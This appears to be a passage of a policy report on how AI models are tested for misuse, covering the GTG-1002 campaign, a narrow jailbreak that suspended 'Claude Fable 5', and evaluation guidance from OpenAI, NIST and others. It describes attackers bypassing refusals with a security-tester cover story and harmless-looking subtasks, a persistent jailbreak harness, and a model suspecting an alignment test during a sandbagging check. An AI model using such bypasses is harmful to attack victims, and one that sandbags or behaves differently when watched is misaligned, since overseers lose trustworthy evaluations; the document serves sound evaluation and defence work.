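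The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided the attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. But Claude's output often overstated its results, listing passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check it.

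Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but does not say which signals led to the detection. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to give earlier warning.

Security specialists outside Anthropic questioned parts of this account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, who doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had not invented anything new. Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could have used to look for the group.

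The strongest doubts concern the 80–90% figure. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, including several operations per second at times, but did not publish the calculation. Ordinary scripts can also work at that speed, so although the pace is good evidence of automation, it is weak evidence of how many decisions the model made. The claim that the campaign took place is more credible, because Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a serious misuse of its own product.

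### Whether earlier tests could have revealed the campaign

Anthropic says that evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but that the speed with which attackers used them at scale still stood out. It did not name the version of Claude involved, so outsiders can't match the campaign to specific pre-release results. If the group used a Claude 4 model, the newest family at the time, that model's published tests had included capture-the-flag puzzles and attacks on simulated networks. Those tests covered many of the necessary skills, but not a skilled team using the model against 30 real organisations.

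A fixed cyber range might well have understated the danger. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, failed to complete AISI's 32-step attack in any of its ten attempts. Unlike a model working alone on one network, GTG-1002 had people to check the model's results and could concentrate on whichever of its 30 targets had the weakest defences. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the investigation knows how well the victims had protected their networks.

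A fixed safeguard test of openly criminal requests would probably also have been too reassuring. The attackers' requests looked innocent, much like the requests in AISI's fraud scripts that got more help from models. An evaluator could have included the security-company cover story in a fixed test, but only after deciding it was worth testing.

An open protocol had a better chance than a fixed one of revealing the bypass. A red team free to use any method to make Claude Code attack a network would probably have tried posing as authorised testers, since that is an obvious excuse for hacking. The scale of the campaign would have been harder to foresee, because few red teams could rehearse an attack lasting days against dozens of organisations. Anthropic's report does not mention whether its testers had tried either.

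The company has since added the attack pattern to its safety controls. Evaluators can now write fixed tests for it, for example by giving a model a long series of harmless-looking tasks and measuring how soon the monitoring system detects the attack.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted security partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models.

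Most of the public detail about the government's concern comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific reasons, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive* describes a broader concern, citing an Axios report that officials were worried about a bypass of the safeguards for cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

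Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave more detail. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. As SecurityWeek reported, Anthropic had also disputed a separate jailbreak claim made soon after the launch.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. On this evidence, the Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard but obtained nothing that other models could not provide.

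The comparison shows that the reported examples were easy, but not that the technique worked only on easy ones. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the model's exceptional cyber skills, which may be right, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Other researchers would need the method to check the claim.

### What the pre-release tests had looked for

Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. This testing included an external bug bounty that lasted more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, according to The Hacker News (2026). External red teams found none on long agentic tasks either.

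Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also includes a fixed test of the safeguards. The company ran ExploitBench, in which a model tries to write working exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It ran each task ten times, and the safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. This is good evidence that the safeguards detect overt attempts to write exploits, but much weaker evidence about requests that look like ordinary programming, because the tasks were not disguised. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

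None of these results contradicts the Amazon finding. The headline result was that testers found no universal jailbreak, while the Amazon researchers seem to have found a narrow one. Anthropic says it warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible for every safeguard in the industry. The testers were free to choose their methods, but the headline result gives no information about narrower bypasses.

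Even if a pre-release tester had found the same technique, Anthropic might not have delayed the launch over it. In its published list of intended blocks, Anthropic rates vulnerability-finding as low-risk when other models can find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 blocks many such requests as a precaution, but the company does not expect it to block all of them. The exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should refuse. Anthropic's defence is that much weaker models could produce the same code.

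The company and the government therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do gets 0, however easy it is to use. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the bypass would get a 0, even though it led to all users losing access to Fable 5. Officials could reasonably ask for an independent rating, since Anthropic drafted the scale and also has a product to sell.

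Open testing revealed this bypass only after the launch, when researchers at another company looked for one. Anthropic's published pages include no case of anyone using it to cause harm. The suspension was therefore a regulatory incident prompted by possible misuse.

### What changed before access returned

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

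The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards before the controls were lifted, and Anthropic says CAISI judged both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have mattered less to the outcome than the weeks of negotiation and the accompanying promises.

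Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a programme where security researchers outside these partnerships can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

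The 99% figure comes from a now-static test of a known attack, so it is weak evidence about variations on that attack.

### Why incidents cannot give a miss rate

It would be useful to know what share of misuse each kind of test fails to catch. Let A be the number of forms of misuse that testing reveals in time for developers to prevent them. Let B be the number that testing misses but that later come to light, and C the number that testing misses and nobody ever notices. Then

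miss rate = (B + C) / (A + B + C)

Incident reports provide information about B alone. The invented figures below show how little that settles.

| Caught in time (A) | Missed, later discovered (B) | Missed, never noticed (C) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 3 | 0 | 3% |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 23% |
| 10 | 3 | 37 | 80% |

The public would see the same three incidents in every row. When a test leads a developer to block a form of misuse, no incident follows, and the public learns of the test's success only if the developer publishes it. Undetected misuse goes unreported. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not what they do with other companies' models. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no records with its developer.

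Even the count of B is unreliable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who discover a bypass may have nowhere to report it. Several leading developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it could produce instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

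Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers grade the severity of reports themselves and have a reason to understate it. Both have a professional interest in the subject, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers. But they quote the programmes' own terms to support their complaint about confidentiality, so it doesn't depend on their judgement.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Malpedia, a public catalogue of research on malicious software, lists 37 labels similar to GTG-1002 for a September 2026 misuse report by Anthropic. Misuse may have grown since 2025, but better monitoring or a broader definition would also increase the count. A developer with no monitoring would have no incidents to report, so its tests would appear to have missed nothing.

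The three cases here don't help fill the gaps. They received a lot of attention, so they are not a random sample, and they are different kinds of events. CRUX was an experiment in which nobody misused anything. The Amazon researchers found a bypass with no known victim. Only GTG-1002 involved misuse, and outsiders can't tell whether earlier testing had missed the weakness or Anthropic had known about it and accepted the risk.

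Evaluators could estimate how many forms of misuse remain undiscovered by having two independent teams search the same model. Suppose one team finds 20 forms, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's discoveries. If its 15 are also a quarter of all the forms that exist, the total is about 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that every form of misuse is equally easy to find and that the teams do not think alike. Two teams with similar training would probably find the same obvious problems and miss the same obscure ones, which would make the estimate too low.

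## What standards, law and developers ask evaluators to do

By the end of 2026, evaluators had much more guidance than a year earlier, although most of it was voluntary and some was still in draft. There is broad agreement in this guidance that evaluators should choose a protocol based on the claim they want to support. Some documents cover more than others, and the most detailed advice is about automated tests with a set list of tasks.

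### Matching the protocol to the claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators links protocols to purposes most directly. It covers three kinds of claim: that a system has a capability, that one system outperforms another, and that safeguards can withstand an attack.

For a capability claim, OpenAI wants evaluators to use the strongest credible set-up, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. They should report the set-up, the effort allowed, and the tokens, money and time used, and explain why the set-up fairly represents real use. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, they should describe the score as a lower bound. In OpenAI's own cyber ranges, for example, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that used compaction, so a test without compaction would have under-elicited the model.

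When comparing systems, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and choose either one shared harness or a standard set of harnesses before they start. They should report token use, cost and known limitations. If they give each system its own optimised set-up, they should label the result as a comparison of whole systems, much as MLPerf's rules require companies to declare differences between divisions.

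To support a claim about safeguards, evaluators should mount the strongest credible attack that the relevant kind of attacker could manage within a stated budget. They should report which safeguards were on, how they attacked, which harness they used and how much effort they spent. Testing with only simple prompts doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop stronger attacks.

OpenAI illustrates this with AISI's test of GPT-5.5. AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak and used Codex to build a harness that inserted it into the conversation, kept it there across turns and applied it to each malicious cyber request. The attack worked across the requests, including in long agentic tasks. But OpenAI had supplied the requests, so the red-teamers could choose only their methods.

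All three kinds of claim start with a capability or behaviour already named. An evaluator could follow the playbook closely and never look for a harm that nobody had named. OpenAI also leaves out claims about misalignment, which concern what a model tends to do rather than what a user can make it do.

The playbook also asks evaluators to check for five problems that can distort a score. A model usually scores higher if it exploits a flaw in the scoring or has seen the answers before, and lower if it refuses, is given an impossible task, or deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Using a fixed protocol doesn't remove these problems. If one model refuses a tenth of the tasks and another refuses none, their scores will give a misleading comparison of their abilities even if both had the same prompt and tools.

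### Advice from a company under test

OpenAI sells the models that evaluators use this playbook to test, so its advice needs checking for bias in the company's favor. Its request that capability evaluators run its models in Codex, at least as a baseline, looks reasonable because many users rely on Codex and evaluators can still try a stronger harness. A better harness would also tend to raise scores for dangerous capabilities, which is not obviously in OpenAI's interest. METR found no clear difference between Codex and its own harness for GPT-5, so using Codex as the baseline may not affect results much.

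The suggestion that Codex could serve as the shared harness for comparing several companies' coding agents is more questionable, because OpenAI's models may be better adapted to OpenAI's tool than its competitors' models are. Outsiders can inspect the open-source code, but they can't tell from it which model the tool suits. An evaluator could reduce the problem by including a second harness from another source, which the playbook allows.

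The word "credible" also leaves room for disagreement. OpenAI's warning about excessive budgets is fair if testers spend $1 million to measure what an amateur could do. But the developer and a tester who makes a living from finding weaknesses both have a stake in what counts as excessive. Evaluators can avoid much of the argument by publishing results at several budgets.

### NIST's draft on benchmarks

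The US government's main document is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents. CAISI released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The International Network's guide still linked to that draft in July, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version. The practices are voluntary.

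The NIST AI 800-2 draft has nine practices in three groups, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. An evaluator first decides what to measure and how people will use the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's principles for designing a protocol as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. External validity means that results under test conditions carry over to the real world, and performance optimisation is NIST's term for elicitation.

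These principles can conflict. Tuning the prompt for each model elicits more of its capability, but takes more resources and complicates comparison between models. NIST says the choice depends on the evaluator's objective. It notes that evaluators assessing high-stakes risks may look at best-case or worst-case behaviour. That would favour searching for a model's maximum performance over a single standard run.

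The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft for treating the harness, the limits on tokens, time and cost, and the rules for stopping an agent as protocol settings. CAISI warns that internet access, another important setting, can let models find the answers online (Smith, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, 2026). In separate advice on cheating, NIST recommends standard rules for what agents may do in each benchmark, so that different evaluators' results are easier to compare.

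NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to claim no more than the benchmark supports. It also suggests considering results for individual test items alongside the average, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Both would help in evaluating misuse risk, where an average can hide one very dangerous task that the model always completes.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of tasks. One always fails on the same 30%, while the other has an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A company would probably prefer the first, because it can learn which tasks not to give the agent. A criminal who can retry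 would often prefer the second, because it has a 99.8% chance of completing any given task at least once in five attempts. Measuring consistency would therefore be useful in safety tests too, but a less consistent model could be more dangerous.

NIST has also begun to cover other kinds of evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft, NIST AI 200-2, with a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests. The method gives organisations freedom in the design, but once that is settled, the people running the test may have no more freedom than in any other fixed protocol.

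In November 2026, NIST issued an initial draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which covers measuring how much AI helps people complete tasks. "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so evaluators planning a study like the laboratory trial with 153 novices do not yet have settled US guidance.

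### The International Network on elicitation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US. Its July 2026 guide builds on the NIST draft and says more about elicitation, which is how evaluators obtain a model's answers. Under the guide, scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model, but how strictly evaluators standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

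A protocol can leave the methods open but fix what counts as success. In the server example, the four specialists could rewrite the prompt and add tools, but they still had to retrieve the same hidden files. If they had also been free to decide what counted as a break-in, nobody could have compared their 31 with the original 12.

The Network treats elicitation as a series of experiments. The evaluator should record each change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. The record should include discarded settings, as AISI's own checklist does. It should also state the reasoning level, the company serving the model, whether the safeguards were on, and any jailbreaks tried. The same model can perform differently on two companies' servers, for example because one accepts only shorter inputs.

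Splitting test items between tuning and final scoring, as the guide recommends, makes the final score less precise. With all 200 questions of a test, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the evaluator uses 150 questions for tuning and keeps 50 for the final score, the margin grows to about 14 points. The Network says its suggested percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of items usually matters more. For a small set of expensive tasks, evaluators may have to write new ones or accept a less precise score.

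The guide also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators settle the experiments and draft the report of results before they start working with the model. Evaluators could preregister much of an open protocol as well as a fixed one. They could set the access, the budget, the definition of success and the stopping rule in advance, and leave testers free to choose their methods. This would make it harder for a team to stop early because the results looked good, or to redefine success after seeing them.

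The guide covers only automated evaluations of language models, and mostly tests that already exist. It excludes red teaming, tests of agents, human uplift studies and open-world evaluations, although it suggests combining several kinds of test and says the Network may cover the excluded kinds later. Evaluators therefore have detailed official advice on improving a score on known tasks, but much less on organising a search for unknown harms. The Network also leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, which matters to small testing organisations.

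### NIST's blind tests

NIST's new blind-test programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), uses a fixed protocol. NIST (2026) published its road map on 24 July. Organisations can supply an original dataset and a task as data providers, or submit a model as model providers. NIST runs the model on the data in a closed environment, so developers never see the test items. It uses the same metrics for every model and plans to publish the scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard.

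At launch, AITE had three tests and results from one model. NIST intends to expand it to hundreds of tests over four phases, at a pace that depends on its capacity and how many organisations take part. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks deal with quantum dots, genomics data and events in video. None tests misuse, and NIST cautions against assuming that a model will perform similarly on other tasks.

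The design could still be useful for testing dangerous capabilities. A laboratory or police force might give NIST sensitive questions that it could never publish. NIST says it will protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. Evaluators could then use the questions for longer than a public set, because developers would have no copy to train on. The questions would not stay blind forever, though, because a developer could submit many versions of a model and use the scores to choose the one that suited the test.

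Participation in AITE is voluntary, so if it ever tested dangerous skills, a developer with something to hide could decline to take part. AITE also has no equivalent of the specialists' fortnight. NIST supplies the data and scoring, but its published plans do not include a team that tries to elicit stronger performance from each model.

The US centre, CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also worked on a held-out test that is closer to misuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test, DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale AI evaluated about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially harmful.

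Scale's research lead says the company wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model, which a set of questions alone can't measure. The result about recognised risks is more informative because it concerns the models' own behaviour. When a model identifies a possible harmful use and answers anyway, answering may be a poor decision, or a reasonable one if the question is mostly harmless. An expert would have to judge which.

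### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter deals with the most serious risks. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the test was meant to measure, not a fault in the test.

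A developer has reasons to use both protocols to meet these criteria. A fixed protocol is the easiest way to show reproducibility, but external validity is hard to show without some open elicitation. An open search is only partly reproducible, because others can rerun the attack that succeeded, but a second team starting from scratch might not find it.

The three criteria do not by themselves require both a fixed and an open track. A developer could fix a strong harness, a large budget and realistic tasks, and argue that this one protocol satisfies all three. Whether a regulator should accept this would depend on how the developer chose the harness. If its staff had spent weeks looking for the best one and kept a record, they would already have done much of what an open track involves.

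### Access and time

Testers' access limits what they can try under an open protocol. With an ordinary customer account, they can test whether a customer could get past the safeguards. To find out what the model would do without its refusals, they need a version with fewer safeguards or permission to fine-tune the model. OpenAI's researchers tested this for gpt-oss by retraining it.

Access to a model's private reasoning can also change an evaluator's conclusion. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, so its answers alone gave no sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment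 test, compared with none of the control runs. It may have answered well because of that suspicion. OpenAI says it has given METR and Apollo access to its models' private reasoning since GPT-5.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It responds to calls by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other technology executives for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Amodei had committed Anthropic to doing this, and Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match it. The signatories want these evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including to systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff. The only exception is the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

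Such access would help with more than elicitation. An evaluator who could talk to engineers might learn about a weakness no one had written a test for, or an incident the company had not published. The letter also covers training, oversight and deployment practices, which an evaluator can't examine by prompting a model. But an attack developed with inside knowledge may be beyond most outsiders, so the evaluator should state which privileges the attack required. Otherwise a reader might think any customer could exploit a weakness that is open only to employees.

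Evaluators also need access for long enough to find serious weaknesses. Suppose four testers each try 50 attacks a day, and each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing a serious weakness. They have an 18% chance of finding it in two days and a 63% chance in ten, the time METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. This calculation assumes independent attempts, but real testers learn from their failures, so extra days could help more than it suggests. Two days of outside testing before a launch will provide little reassurance, even though the developer can truthfully announce that it took place.

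### Publishing evidence without publishing the attack

Open testing can produce a working attack, and publishing the details could help criminals, but withholding everything leaves the public with only the developer's word. The signatories propose that companies may remove material from a report only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Evaluators would otherwise publish their findings, evidence and methods, the access they had, and the terms they worked under. They could also speak directly to the company's board.

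"Security" and "intellectual property" are broad enough that a company could use them to remove an embarrassing finding. The letter doesn't say who would settle a dispute. Evaluators could publish the success rate, the budget and the general type of attack, and share the attack's exact text only with the developer and a government institute. Readers could then judge how serious the result was without being able to repeat it.

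The return of Claude Fable 5 shows why the terms of publication matter. The government had plenty of access, but the public learned of CAISI's favourable verdict on the safeguards from Anthropic. Outsiders could not see what the centre had tried, how long it had spent or whether it had reservations.

### Independence and funding

The signatories would let evaluators take money from developers, provided that no frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluators, they have no other significant business with such companies, and their pay does not depend on their findings. A flat fee could meet these conditions, but an evaluator may still soften its conclusions if it expects a company that dislikes its report to hire someone else next year. The signatories therefore also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering result. A fund that several companies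 pay into, without any say over who receives the money, might provide such funding.

They also want each company to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. An open protocol would then depend less on one team's habits. If the teams worked separately, comparing their lists could also give a rough estimate of what they had all missed.

Some signatories have an interest in the proposals because they work for or lead METR, FAR.AI and SecureBio, organisations that could do this work, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The proposals would give evaluators more access and more secure funding, but would also impose duties on them, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing their methods. Some evaluators have begun to adopt AEF-1, a standard that sets out terms of this kind, but the signatories acknowledge that far more work is needed.

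A company can announce that it has embedded an evaluator without meeting any of the five conditions. The announcement means much more if the company publishes the contract's main terms, especially who can remove findings, who can end the arrangement, and what then happens to the funding.

Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees, but they can face political pressure. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two anonymous former officials who said in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement might bring the centre more influence and money. At the time of the report, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, including reports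 on how safely particular systems performed. It still issues guidance, and its draft on uplift appeared about two weeks after the AP report.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The shortage of money probably affects open testing more than fixed testing, because every search for new attacks needs specialists.

### What the guidance fixes and leaves free

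The table covers the guidance that goes into enough detail to compare.

| Guidance | What stays fixed | What evaluators or participants can choose | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for a capability claim | The capability in question | The harness, tools and elicitation, up to what a capable user could manage | The set-up, effort and cost, and why the set-up is credible |
| OpenAI, for a comparison | Tasks, scoring, budget, and one harness or a standard set | The harness or set, before testing starts | Token use, cost and known limitations |
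| OpenAI, for a safeguard claim | The behaviour, the type of attacker and the budget | The attack and its harness | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy and the effort |
| NIST, AI 800-2 draft | The objective and the chosen benchmark | Prompts, harness and limits that suit the objective | Settings, uncertainty and suitably limited claims |
| International Network | Scoring criteria and the final test items | Prompts and settings, tuned on separate items | Each change and its effect, discarded settings, and whether safeguards were on |
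| NIST, blind tests | Data, tasks and metrics | Which model or dataset to submit | NIST publishes the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Minimum terms for independence and access | Any reasonable evaluation method | Methods, findings, access and the terms of the evaluation |
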